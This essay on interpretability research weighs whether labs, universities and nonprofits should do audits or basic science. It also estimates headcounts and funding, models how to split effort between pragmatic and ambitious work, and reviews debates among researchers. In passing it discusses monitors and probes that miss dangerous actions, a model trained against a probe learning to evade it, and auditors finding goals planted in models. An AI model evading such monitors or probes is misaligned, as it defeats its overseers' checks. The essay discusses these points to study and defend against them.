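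How much the missing access matters depends on the question. An interpretability researcher would probably rather have another month with the checkpoints than access to the developer's Slack. But an assessor who wants to know whether staff ignored a warning needs to read their messages to one another. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need enough resources, and that their findings have to affect the developer's decisions. OpenAI's pilots have hardly begun, so there is no evidence yet on whether the findings will affect its decisions.

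### Comparative advantage

Labs have better access than universities to almost everything, but the economic principle of comparative advantage suggests that universities should still specialise in some kinds of research. Suppose a lab researcher can produce either six audits of AI models or three basic results about how networks work in a year, while a university researcher can produce either one audit or two basic results.

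| Researcher | Audits a year | Or basic results a year | Cost of one basic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 6 | 3 | 2 audits |
| University | 1 | 2 | Half an audit |
| University with better access | 4 | 2 | 2 audits |

The lab researcher is better than the university researcher at both audits and basic research, but each basic result takes her four months, enough time for two audits. The university researcher gives up only half an audit for each basic result, so the university should do the basic research.

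If each researcher splits the year equally between audits and basic work, together they produce 3.5 audits and 2.5 basic results. Suppose instead that the university researcher does only basic work and produces two results. The lab researcher can then spend two months on the remaining half result and ten on audits. They still produce 2.5 basic results but complete five audits.

With better access, the university researcher can do four audits a year, and a basic result takes her as long as two audits, the same ratio as at the lab. The pair produce five audits and 2.5 basic results whether they divide their time equally or specialise as before, so the university no longer has a comparative advantage in basic work. If still better access let her do five audits a year, she should do the audits and leave the basic work to the lab.

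Access changes a researcher's comparative advantage only if it changes the ratio between the two kinds of output. A shared computer that let the university researcher produce twice as much of either, two audits or four basic results, would make her more productive, but she would still give up half an audit for each basic result. The National Deep Inference Fabric may be closer to this case, whereas permission to study an unreleased model helps mainly with audits.

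### Labs, universities and nonprofits

The example suggests that labs should do most of the urgent audits of their own models. They should also do some basic research, because a university can't study how a behaviour develops during frontier training unless someone gives it the checkpoints. Without them, only a lab can do this work, even if it has to give up many audits to do so.

A nonprofit with people inside a lab may have a comparative advantage in audits even if it works more slowly than the lab. Suppose one of its researchers could produce either three audits or one basic result a year, while the lab would give up only two audits for each basic result. She should do audits, since she would give up more of them to do basic research. This advantage lasts only as long as her access, which may end after six weeks and leave her studying open-weight models like everyone else.

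The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example also counts all audits as equally valuable, although people may have good reason to trust an outsider's audit more than a company's audit of its own product. If one outside audit is worth four internal ones, the university researcher's single audit counts as four, and she loses her comparative advantage in basic work even if her access doesn't improve.

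### Should universities do the ambitious work?

A common piece of advice is that universities should attempt the slow, ambitious work that companies neglect, because universities, unlike companies, don't have release deadlines. But Google DeepMind's team has said that its pragmatic approach may help outsiders even more than people at AI companies, because simple methods tend to need less computing power and infrastructure.

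The remark is a good argument against some ambitious projects at universities. OpenAI's sparse models take so much computing power that few universities could afford to train them at a useful size. But a student can do other ambitious work cheaply, such as trying to reverse-engineer a toy network on a laptop or studying the neurons of a 32-billion-parameter model on one rented processor. And some pragmatic work, such as auditing an unreleased model, requires access that universities can't buy. Cost therefore doesn't distinguish ambitious work from pragmatic work very well.

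It is unclear how much universities' cheap, ambitious work applies to frontier models. The Google DeepMind team is wary of toy models and very small language models because researchers may end up explaining quirks that larger models don't share. It thinks projects using them can be excellent but wants a stronger case for them. Universities can contribute a great deal with patience and little money only if their findings usually carry over to larger models. Labs could check this by testing a sample of university results on their own models, which would take them much less time than producing the results.

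Whether a method is simple also depends on access. Circuit tracing is difficult for researchers who must first train transcoders, the SAE-like networks it relies on, but the Google DeepMind team regards it as a standard tool once transcoders are available. Free releases can therefore let university researchers use some methods that were previously too expensive, whatever their goals.

Universities may also be better than labs at some practical work. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez describes a University of Oxford plan for a tool that a doctor could question about an AI's diagnosis. The tool would explain in medical terms what happened inside the model. If the doctor pointed out a mistaken assumption, such as a link between tiredness and iron deficiency that doesn't hold for a particular group of patients, the tool would find the part of the model responsible,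 edit it and check for side effects.

Barez compares the plan with two recent methods that train one network to interpret another's activations, one using about 100 million tokens of web text and the other about a million examples. Barez wants to rely on experts' corrections instead of ever more training data, and to judge an explanation by whether it helps the experts catch errors. A university with a medical school has an obvious advantage here. However, the tool is still a proposal, and permanent edits to a medical model would need very careful testing.

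Universities should therefore look for questions they can study using open-weight models, or that need experts they already employ, and leave urgent audits of closed models to researchers with access to them. Many of these will be basic research questions. But universities are less patient than the people who tell them to do ambitious work assume, because doctoral students need publications within a few years.

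### How independent outsiders are

Outside audits deserve extra trust only if the auditors are free to report findings the company dislikes. They handle this in different ways. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks client companies to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses work if payment depends on the result, and it doesn't accept separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power and must approve the staff who take part.

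Refusing payment removes one reason for assessors to please OpenAI, but they still have the most important one, which is that they depend on it for access. Transluce hopes for a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, and Apollo would presumably like to be invited back too, but OpenAI decides whether either happens. An assessor that publishes a harsh report risks losing the access it needs to do its work. A rule guaranteeing access for qualified assessors would protect them better than any policy on payment.

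Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, and Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire rejected an acquisition approach from OpenAI. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI may still get useful safety tools from it, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent audit in the same sense as the other three.

University researchers who study open-weight models are often the most independent, because they need nobody's permission to run or publish an experiment. But they also have the least access to the models that cause the most concern. As outside researchers get more access to a frontier model, the company that developed it gains more control over what they can see and say.

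### When outsiders move into labs

Outside groups also lose people to the companies they evaluate. Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their own careers in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 and later worked on alignment tests at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI, where she had once been an intern. Tomek Korbak came from Anthropic, a rival lab, and became OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

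Such moves can help outsiders, because someone who has worked at an evaluator knows what its staff need to see. They can also create conflicts of interest if people assess former colleagues or an organization they hope to join. OpenAI has rules for its embedded assessors on disclosing conflicts and on "cool off" periods.

OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in October 2026. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information, which they dispute, and said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues said they feared that their former coworkers would now be afraid to work openly with outside groups. If they are right, the assessors could have all the access in their contracts and still learn less, because employees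 would be more guarded with them.

Funders lose staff to labs too. Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research into the risks of advanced AI, left in 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith says he was speaking only for himself but had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

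In the earlier example, a university researcher who moves to a lab could produce three basic results a year instead of two, because she would have better models and more computing power. If the lab assigns her audits instead, the field gains six audits a year but loses the two basic results she would have produced at the university. The field also has one fewer person who can criticise the lab without needing approval.

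## How many people and how much money each approach has

The equivalent of roughly 200 to 600 full-time researchers worked on interpretability in late 2025, and about two-fifths of their effort went into pragmatic projects. Both figures are rough because the headcount depends on who counts as an interpretability researcher, and the pragmatic share depends mostly on how one classifies work that could serve either goal. Spending is harder to estimate because the big AI companies don't publish their budgets for each research topic.

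### Four ways to count

Most estimates count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person's full working time for a year. The estimator looks at a research group's website, guesses how many members do research, and labels the group with an approach. This method works badly for people who change topic. A researcher who spends January to March on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the rest of the year on probes should count as 0.25 FTE for SAEs and 0.75 FTE for probes. A count made in February would assign her entirely to SAEs, and a careless count in December might include her as one FTE in both categories.

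Papers are easier to count than people, since each has a date and a topic. But a study of SAEs that ended in March may not appear until a conference in December, and labs do a lot of work that never becomes a paper. Ten people could spend two months auditing a model and contribute only a few pages to a long safety report. Paper counts therefore tend to underrepresent labs compared with universities, and work that applies methods compared with work that invents them.

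Grant records show real payments, but they often give more detail about the recipient than about the work. The US grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric, for example, supports both goals. Adding up grants can also count the same money twice when one funder passes it to another. Grant records also leave out what labs spend on their own staff.

Asking researchers how they divide their time could avoid much of this guesswork, but the result would depend on who answered. If the field were evenly divided, and 40% of pragmatic researchers replied but only 20% of ambitious ones did, two-thirds of the replies would come from pragmatic researchers. In their survey, Mosbach and colleagues didn't ask how people spend their time.

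### Counting by organisation

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety at 67 active organisations, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. It gives each organisation a single label. The ten groups labelled "interpretability" have 122 FTEs, about a fifth of the total. The largest are Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29), Transluce (15) and David Bau's lab (12).

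Giving each organization a single label overcounts interpretability researchers in some places and undercounts them in others. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability staff, although the company has many other safety teams. All 30 at Google DeepMind count as "misc", so one of the best-known interpretability teams is missing from the 122. OpenAI and FAR.AI are also counted under labels other than interpretability.

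The analyst looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and each group's research, then made "an intuitive guess". Readers thought the guesses were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. Another noticed that the new version had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50–100%. The analyst replied that some of the increase came from a simpler model, which assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. On the EA Forum copy of the post, however, the analyst also admitted to not having heard of some organisations that a reader listed. If the interpretability count is too low by the same 50–100%, the true figure would be between 183 and 244.

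### Counting by research topic

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counts by topic instead, which suits the question better. Coefficient Giving funded the review, which covers the year to 30 November 2025 and draws on about 800 links to papers, posts and organisations. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, though they asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best.

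The review lists 14 categories under "white-box safety", its heading for interpretability. Arb Research didn't sort them by goal, so the last column below does, based on what would count as success, as in the table of Open Philanthropy's topics.

| Category | What researchers do | FTEs | Works listed | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Find circuits and test what they do | 100–200 | 33 | Ambitious |
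| Sparse coding | Develop and study SAEs and related methods | 50–100 | 44 | Ambitious |
| Causal abstractions | Test whether a network follows a simpler algorithm | 10–30 | 3 | Ambitious |
| Learning dynamics | Study how structure develops during training | 10–50 | 14 | Ambitious |
| Representation geometry | Study how a network arranges its features | 10–50 | 13 | Ambitious |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to concrete safety problems | 30–60 | 3 | Pragmatic |
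| Lie and deception detectors | Detect false or deceptive answers | 10–50 | 11 | Pragmatic |
| Monitoring concepts | Watch activations for signs of refusal, deception or planning | 50–100 | 11 | Pragmatic |
| Activation engineering | Steer models by changing activations | 20–100 | 15 | Pragmatic |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Find what a model knows but doesn't say | 20–40 | 9 | Mixed |
| Model diffing | Find what further training changed inside a model | 10–30 | 9 | Mixed |
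| Data attribution | Trace behaviour back to training examples | 30–60 | 12 | Mixed |
| Human inductive biases | Compare how people and networks learn | 4 | 6 | Mixed |
| Other interpretability | Various | 30–60 | 19 | Mixed |
| Total | | 384–934 | 202 | |

The upper total is larger than the growth analysis's figure for all of technical AI safety. Arb Research probably includes more academics, but it also lists some people in several categories, such as Neel Nanda, who is in five of the 14. The review doesn't explain whether the FTE ranges divide these people's time or count them repeatedly. If they count the average person 1.5 times, the true total is between 256 and 623.

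The estimate of 200 to 600 people combines this corrected range with the corrected count by organisation. Both sources give a growth rate of about 20% a year. At that rate, the field would have between 240 and 720 people by late 2026.

The review covers a few related topics elsewhere, such as tools that use AI to explain AI, which are Transluce's main work. Including them would add only 18 to 60 FTEs.

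### The figure of 30 to 60

*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a web page from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, gives the most direct estimate of pragmatic work, 30 to 60 FTEs. At the midpoint of every range, that would be 45 of the 659 FTEs in interpretability, or about 7%. This leaves out most of the people who build probes, lie detectors and steering vectors, because the review lists them separately. Adding those three categories raises the pragmatic share to 32%.

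The figure may also include one group of people twice. The entries for pragmatic and "other" interpretability have the same range and the same list of ten names. The list includes the philosopher David Chalmers, whose work in the review is a conceptual paper on how to interpret AI. Perhaps the reviewers split one category in two and forgot to update the details.

### Estimating the pragmatic share

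The categories above add up to 110–310 FTEs of pragmatic work, 180–430 of ambitious work and 94–194 of mixed work. The pragmatic share is:

share = (P + wM) / (P + A + M)

P, A and M are the pragmatic, ambitious and mixed totals, and w is the fraction of mixed work that counts as pragmatic. Taking the midpoint of every range and splitting the mixed work equally (w = 0.5) gives a pragmatic share of (210 + 72) / 659, or about 43%.

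The pragmatic share is lowest when pragmatic work is at the bottom of its range and ambitious work is at the top, and highest in the reverse case. In the last column of the next table, 50 people at Anthropic are counted under pragmatic instead of ambitious work.

| How mixed work counts | Lowest share | Middle share | Highest share | Middle share after moving Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
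| All ambitious | 15% | 32% | 53% | 39% |
| Half and half | 25% | 43% | 61% | 50% |
| All pragmatic | 32% | 54% | 74% | 61% |

The full range, from 15% to 74%, is too wide to be very informative, but its ends are very unlikely, because every guess about pragmatic work would have to be wrong in one direction and every guess about ambitious work in the other. If each true figure is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the errors are independent, and mixed work is divided equally, the share would fall between about 36% and 50% in 95% of cases. If Arb Research overestimated every category by the same proportion, the share wouldn't change.

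The middle share depends more on classification than on headcount. Moving the mixed categories from one side to the other changes it by 22 percentage points. The classification of sparse coding is also debatable, because researchers developed SAEs mainly in the hope of a general account of networks, but several works in this category use them to steer models or remove knowledge. Treating sparse coding as mixed raises the middle share from 43% to 48%. Dropping either of the two entries that may be duplicates lowers the share by at most four points.

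Counting only the work under the white-box heading may leave out some pragmatic work. Google DeepMind's team tries reading a model's written reasoning before looking inside the model, and Arb Research lists the monitoring of written reasoning as a black-box topic with 10 to 100 FTEs. Counting all of it as pragmatic interpretability would raise the middle share to 47%, though many of the people doing it would not call themselves interpretability researchers.

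### After Anthropic's change of priorities

The year covered by Arb Research's review ended just before Google DeepMind's team announced its new goal, but the review treats that announcement as the main example of pragmatic interpretability. It lists Chris Olah of Anthropic under reverse engineering, which no longer fits his team's work after the change in priorities that Lindsey described in December 2026.

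Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* puts Anthropic's interpretability team, which it describes as the largest in the world, at 40 to 60 people. If the team has 50 people, moving them from ambitious to pragmatic work raises the middle share from 43% to 50%. The share would rise to 49% with a team of 40 and to 52% with a team of 60.

Moving the whole team probably goes too far, since it still does some basic research. If only half of the 50 moved, the share would be 47%. The 2025 figures already include some Anthropic work in the pragmatic categories, such as Lindsey's under monitoring concepts. A share of 45–50% therefore seems reasonable for late 2026 if nothing else changed, but Goodfire published ambitious research on neurons that year, and nobody has recounted the whole field since.

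Lab reorganisations can also distort the count. In 2025 Arb Research listed Lindsey's "model psychiatry" group separately from Olah's interpretability team. If a company merged two such groups, it could seem to have hired interpretability researchers even though nobody had joined or changed projects.

### What published work shows

Pragmatic research makes up a smaller share of the works Arb Research lists than of the full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) it estimates. Of the 202 listings, 107 are in ambitious categories, 40 in pragmatic ones and 55 in mixed ones. Dividing the mixed works equally between ambitious and pragmatic gives a pragmatic share of 33%, ten percentage points below its share of estimated FTEs. Some works appear under more than one heading, so the number of separate works is below 202.

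Differences in how much each group publishes may explain part of the gap. Sparse coding has 44 works for a midpoint of 75 FTEs, or about one for every 1.7 FTEs. Pragmatic interpretability has 3 works for 45 FTEs, or one for every 15. Researchers who help with product releases may have less to publish, but the difference is so large that the staff figure for pragmatic interpretability may be too high. The lists of works are also incomplete, since Arb Research calls them "some outputs".

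Counts by company are even cruder. The review's counts cover all kinds of safety research, with 21 works for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and 6 for Meta. Judging by their titles, five of Google DeepMind's 14 works are about interpretability, and none of those five is an attempt to reverse-engineer a network. This matches the team's description of its goals.

Anthropic's *Research*, an index of the company's teams, listed 35 interpretability posts in December 2026, compared with 50 on alignment and 39 from the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Interpretability made up 15% of the 232 posts across seven teams. Post counts are a poor measure of staff or money, because a post may describe anything from a week's work to a year's. The index also doesn't separate ambitious posts from pragmatic ones.

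### Spending and the 40% claim

Public estimates of spending are much weaker than the staff counts. Longterm Wiki puts philanthropic funding for all of AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. One of its pages gives $75–150 million a year for interpretability. Its page on mechanistic interpretability gives "$100M+", but in one place describes this as the combined cost of internal safety research at the major labs, which would include much more than interpretability. Arb Research doesn't collect public funding figures, and its "funded by" entry for sparse coding begins "everyone, roughly".

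Longterm Wiki is also a source for the claim that interpretability receives over 40% of AI safety funding. The page attributes the figure to a "2025 analysis" that it neither names nor links to. Further down, it applies the figure to mechanistic interpretability and constitutional AI together. Constitutional AI trains models to follow written principles and has little to do with looking inside them, so even if the combined figure is right, interpretability's share could be far smaller.

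The 40% may have come from a simple division, though this is only a guess. Adding $100 million of lab spending to $110–130 million of philanthropy gives $210–230 million, and $100 million is 43–48% of that. But that calculation would count all of the labs' safety spending as interpretability spending.

The 40% claim is unlikely to be true of philanthropy alone. The interpretability groups in the growth analysis have 53 FTEs, excluding Anthropic and Goodfire. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $11 million a year, less than a tenth of the philanthropic total for 2024. Even if there were twice as many relevant researchers, the share would be under 20%. The 40% figure is not reliable enough to use until the analysis behind it is available.

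Money can also be split quite differently from people, because labs pay much more. Suppose 100 interpretability researchers at labs cost $1 million each and 300 elsewhere cost $150,000 each, for a total of $145 million. If 50 people at Anthropic moved from ambitious to pragmatic work, that would shift 12.5% of the researchers but 34% of the spending. Counting computing costs would probably widen the gap, since labs have more computing power.

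### What labs could disclose

Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five leading companies it compares, but it doesn't estimate how many of the safety staff work on interpretability. As a listed company, Anthropic must report its total spending on research and development, but American rules don't require it to break the total down by team.

Labs could help most by disclosing how many full-time-equivalent staff worked on interpretability in a fixed year, and roughly how they divided their time among audits and investigations, building tools, and basic science. Disclosure from Anthropic alone would remove about eight percentage points of uncertainty from the middle estimate of the pragmatic share, which is how much that estimate changes between moving nobody and moving all 50 people. The same information would improve spending estimates even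 more, especially if labs also published how much computing power each kind of work used.

Labs can't fully answer the question, because much of the mixed work takes place at universities. To measure that work, Arb Research could ask the people it already consults how they split their time between the two goals, and count each person once.

Labs could also report how many interpretability researchers joined, left or changed projects during the year, which an annual headcount doesn't show.

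## How the field's effort should be divided

Pragmatic projects probably took up 45–50% of interpretability researchers' time in late 2026. People who argue about whether this is too much are often answering different questions: how much of AI safety research should be interpretability, how much of interpretability should be ambitious, or where the next researcher should go.

Someone can think that interpretability has too many researchers and still want a larger share of those who remain to attempt a full account of a network. Shares can also mislead, because an approach's share can rise without anyone starting new work on it. If a field of 100 people has 45 pragmatic researchers, and 10 of the ambitious ones leave for another branch of AI safety, the pragmatic share rises to 50%.

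### A model of the split

Suppose a share x of the field does pragmatic work and the rest does ambitious work. A simple formula for the value of their results is:

V = a√x + b√(1 − x)

Here a is the value the field would produce if everyone were pragmatic, and b is the value if everyone were ambitious. The square roots represent diminishing returns: four times as many people produce only twice as much, because the first arrivals take the best projects. At the best split, one more researcher would add the same value on either side, so a/√x = b/√(1 − x). Solving for x gives:

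x = a² / (a² + b²)

| Value if all pragmatic (a) | Value if all ambitious (b) | Best pragmatic share | Value of an even split, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 94% | 86% |
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 95% |

Two people can accept this argument and still disagree about the split. Someone who thinks ambitious work is half as valuable as pragmatic work will want 80% of the field to do pragmatic work, while someone who values them equally will want 50%. Neither can prove the other wrong, because a and b depend on future discoveries and AI systems.

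They may also disagree about how quickly the good projects run out. If a is 2 and b is 1, the best pragmatic share is 80% when returns follow a square root. It rises to 97% if returns diminish more slowly (a power of 0.8) and falls to 72% if they diminish faster (a power of 0.25).

Moderate mistakes do little harm, however. A field that divides its effort evenly when one approach should get 80% loses only 5% of the possible value. Abandoning an approach can lose much more. If a and b are equal, a field that puts all its effort into pragmatic work loses 29%. Avoiding the extremes therefore matters more than finding the exact share.

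### What the formula leaves out

Ambitious research may be unlikely to succeed but enormously valuable if it does. One way to allow for this is to treat b as an average. If success would be worth 100, a 1% chance of it makes b equal to 1. With a at 2, the best pragmatic share is 94% if the chance of success is 0.5%, 80% if it is 1%, and 50% if it is 2%. Researchers cannot tell from the evidence available today which of these small probabilities is right.

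Partial success may also be worth very little, as one researcher argued in the discussion below *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critical essay by Segerie (2023). In this view, mechanistic interpretability is useful only if researchers can explain about 90% of what training put in almost any randomly chosen part of a model. For a model with a trillion parameters, the explanation might fill at least 200,000 pages.

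Suppose ambitious work produces nothing until it has 60% of the field, and then produces a value of 1. With a at 2, an all-pragmatic field would produce 2, and a field with 60% ambitious researchers would produce about 2.26. Compromising on an even split would be the worst of the three choices, producing only 1.41.

The two approaches can also help each other. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because they hoped to find a general account of networks, and investigators later used them to uncover a planted goal. Audits also reveal strange behaviour that basic scientists want to explain. Adding a term for this mutual benefit, such as 2√(x(1 − x)), increases the value of dividing effort between the two approaches. With a at 2 and b at 1, it lowers the best pragmatic share from 80% to about 61%.

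Deadlines, by contrast, reduce the value of ambitious work. Suppose ambitious work would be worth 3 with unlimited time, but has only a one-in-three chance of finishing before very powerful AI arrives. Its average value, b, falls to 1, and the best pragmatic share rises from 31% to 80%. Pragmatic work can lose value too. If a tool built for today's models has only a 50% chance of working on the models that matter most, the value of pragmatic work, a, falls from 2 to 1, and with b also at 1 an even split is best. Short timelines favour pragmatic work because ambitious researchers have less time and the important models will probably resemble today's.

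### How much interpretability AI safety needs

Segerie thought in 2023 that interpretability had too large a share of AI safety research, and argued that for almost any safety goal, researchers would probably do better without it. For example, a company would be more likely to discover deception by its model through prompting than by finding a circuit. Segerie wanted more work on coordination between companies and governments, arguing that enough coordination could prevent a catastrophe, whereas no amount of interpretability could guarantee this.

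Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, strongly disagreed with the reasoning. He said that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and that interpretability seemed the best hope for a principled understanding of neural networks. But he agreed that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight, judging by the number of junior researchers' projects on it.

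Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, described interpretability as a bet on new "affordances", meaning new things researchers can do with a model that other safety methods can then use. In a method called debate, for instance, AI systems criticise each other's arguments. With good enough interpretability, they could also criticise each other's internal reasoning. If Shah is right, some of interpretability's value will show up in other parts of AI safety, and comparing each area's results separately will miss it.

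The right share for interpretability also depends on what its researchers would otherwise do. A researcher who had helped run ARENA, a training programme for AI safety, said they had chosen mechanistic interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. If half of 100 newcomers would otherwise work outside AI safety, turning all 100 away from interpretability would add only 50 people to the rest of the field.

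Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has been more consistently sceptical. He left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, though he included using AI to defend computer systems. When Google DeepMind's team changed course in 2025, he said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and that the approach had dominated for years. He partly blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. On this view, the field put too much effort into interpretability from the start.

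Hendrycks can point out that he published his doubts years before most of the disappointing results. But research that is unlikely to succeed can fail and still have been worth trying. To show that the early investment was a mistake, he would need to argue that its chance of success, given what people knew then, was too low to justify it. Ambitious researchers would also deny that the work has failed.

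Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reached a milder conclusion. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, summarised his view as being that mechanistic interpretability is "probably too popular relative to other alignment research". Nanda used to think it had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium-sized one. He thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead, but that the field still needs people.

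Nanda argues for keeping interpretability because no single safeguard will be enough, so developers need several imperfect ones. How much each adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text misses 10% of dangerous actions and a probe misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of the actions get past both. If the probe catches only actions that the text monitor also catches, 10% still get through. Safety researchers therefore have more reason to work on interpretability as models write down less of their reasoning, provided that its tools catch dangerous actions that text monitors miss.

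Even if researchers agreed on how to divide effort between pragmatic and ambitious interpretability work, they would still have to choose which projects to pursue. One pragmatic project might matter more to a lab's safety plans than the next ten, and the same could be true of an ambitious project elsewhere.

### Researchers' tastes and the next recruit

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team called for more pragmatic researchers "on the margin", in universities as well as companies. The team thought the field already had more than enough curiosity-driven work because researchers like doing it, but it did not ask anyone to stop reverse-engineering networks.

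Whether this advice makes sense depends on how much one more researcher would add on each side. Under the formula, that is a/√x for pragmatic work and b/√(1 − x) for ambitious work, where x is the pragmatic share of the field. If that share was 43% in 2025, the next pragmatic researcher would have added about 2.3 times as much as the next ambitious one with a = 2 and b = 1, but only about 1.15 times as much with a = b.

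Curiosity-driven work, however, is broader than ambitious work. A study of one odd neuron may satisfy a researcher's curiosity without contributing much to a complete account of anything. The team acknowledged that it could not easily tell whether reverse-engineering itself was overcrowded. Someone could therefore accept the team's point about curiosity and still think that too few people were seriously trying to reverse-engineer a network.

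Researchers are also not interchangeable. Someone replying to Segerie pointed out that people rarely do good work on a problem that doesn't excite them, especially if they never feel they are making progress. If an ambitious researcher would be only half as productive on pragmatic projects, switching would be worthwhile only at a ratio above 2, so 2.3 would barely justify it and 1.15 would fall well short. The team's advice is therefore more useful to newcomers who haven't specialised than to people who have spent years learning to trace circuits.

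### Gao's case for lasting knowledge

Leo Gao's main argument for the ambitious side is that very capable AI will probably look quite different from current models, so researchers should prefer knowledge that still applies when models change. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares a safety method that nobody understands to a program that someone has fixed by switching settings at random. Either may work for now, but nobody knows what will break it. Researchers who understood why a method worked could tell which changes might break it. Gao thinks that many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

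Ambitious researchers could spend years on a goal nobody can define without noticing that they were making no progress. Gao replies that developers have made rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence without a precise definition of that either. He suggests testing an explanation of a feature by using it to predict when the feature will be active, replacing the real activations with the predictions, and checking whether the model still performs as well. Researchers can make this test stricter as their methods improve, as they can with existing tests of circuits.

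This is a good answer to the charge that ambitious work has no feedback, but a weaker one to the question of how much the work is worth, because researchers could keep improving their scores on small models without ever explaining a large one. Gao expects the small models to help, because researchers with a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would learn a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. It is unknown whether this would continue through much larger models.

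Some readers who doubted that full understanding was possible still wanted a place for research that aims for it. One said that ambitious projects seemed especially likely to give researchers new abilities and more likely to apply to very different AI systems. Another argued that pragmatic methods are limited because a model trained against a probe may learn to evade it, while someone with a deeper understanding could correct the cause of the problem. This reader thought a project should count as "promising" if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if its current results look very limited.

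That standard would keep many ambitious projects alive, including some that will never work. The case for it is strongest when researchers have ten years, or when AI can do ten years' work much sooner. Cammarata imagines AI agents running experiments on neurons at a scale people couldn't manage, which would shorten the wait. But the same agents could speed up pragmatic work too, so they don't obviously strengthen the case for ambitious work.

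### Whether anyone can plan a breakthrough

In 2025 Ngo made a more basic objection to Google DeepMind's advice. He thought researchers are less likely to make important discoveries if they choose projects by asking how they will have an impact, where they have an advantage and whether the work will be useful within ten years. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before working out the theories, and people who demand such a prediction may never start.

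Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from marginal improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. He wanted Ngo to acknowledge that Ngo's objection depended on doubting this. Ngo then said he regretted calling the other approach "marginalist" and distinguished three kinds of safety work. The first, he said, doesn't aim to solve the problem of misaligned AI. The second treats it as an engineering problem and tries to fix the faults in particular models. The third, which he wanted more of, is scientific work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether a solution would work.

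Ngo denied believing that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. But he thought engineering work reduced risk only if people got lucky, and might do harm. The roughly two areas of AI safety that seemed reliably good to him were mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason. Shah thought any part of AI safety, including the scientific part, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that engineering work still reduced risk considerably on average.

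In the formula, Ngo gives a low or very uncertain value to a, and Shah gives it a high one. Examples from the history of science can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether partial fixes will work on dangerous AI. Another participant doubted that curiosity was a safe guide, since it had also driven much of the research that made AI powerful. Ngo answered that AI researchers had spent the field's first decades trying to understand thinking, but had put this aside when they found that larger networks performed better.

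Ngo's point about Newton and Darwin is also more convincing for single projects than for a whole field. A funder can't predict which curious researcher will make a discovery, but it can decide to support 50 of them instead of 20, and then leave them alone. His argument therefore gives a reason to protect some researchers from constant questions about impact, but it doesn't show how many.

### What the pragmatic test selects

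*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, the 2026 essay that criticised judging interpretability against black-box methods, compares the problem to keeping two scoreboards. One records what researchers have learned about a model's internals, and the other records whether they have improved a practical result, such as catching more deception. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. The essay warns that people may gradually stop checking the first scoreboard because practical results are easier to read.

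Suppose a lab tries ten interpretability methods and continues only the two that outperform a black-box baseline. If outperforming the baseline is unrelated to how much a method reveals about the model, there is an 80% chance that the most informative method is among the eight the lab dropped. The chance is lower if more informative methods also tend to perform better, as pragmatic researchers expect, but nobody has measured how strong that correlation is.

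The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic's method for putting activations into words. Researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of the explanation, so the method teaches them little about the mechanism, and the details it invents could make it unreliable for safety. The criticism about mechanisms is fair, but the essay underrates the method's usefulness, since the method helped auditors find a planted motive.

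Google DeepMind's team partly addresses the general problem, because some of its proxy tasks, such as discovering a goal planted in a model, test understanding directly. These tasks keep understanding in use as a measure of progress, but they protect less of the ambitious work, since the team still wants every project to connect in some way to making advanced AI safe.

The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the practical result. That is sensible advice for a single project, because its researchers need to know what would count as success. A whole field can do both, as long as its funders and reviewers don't judge all its work by practical results.

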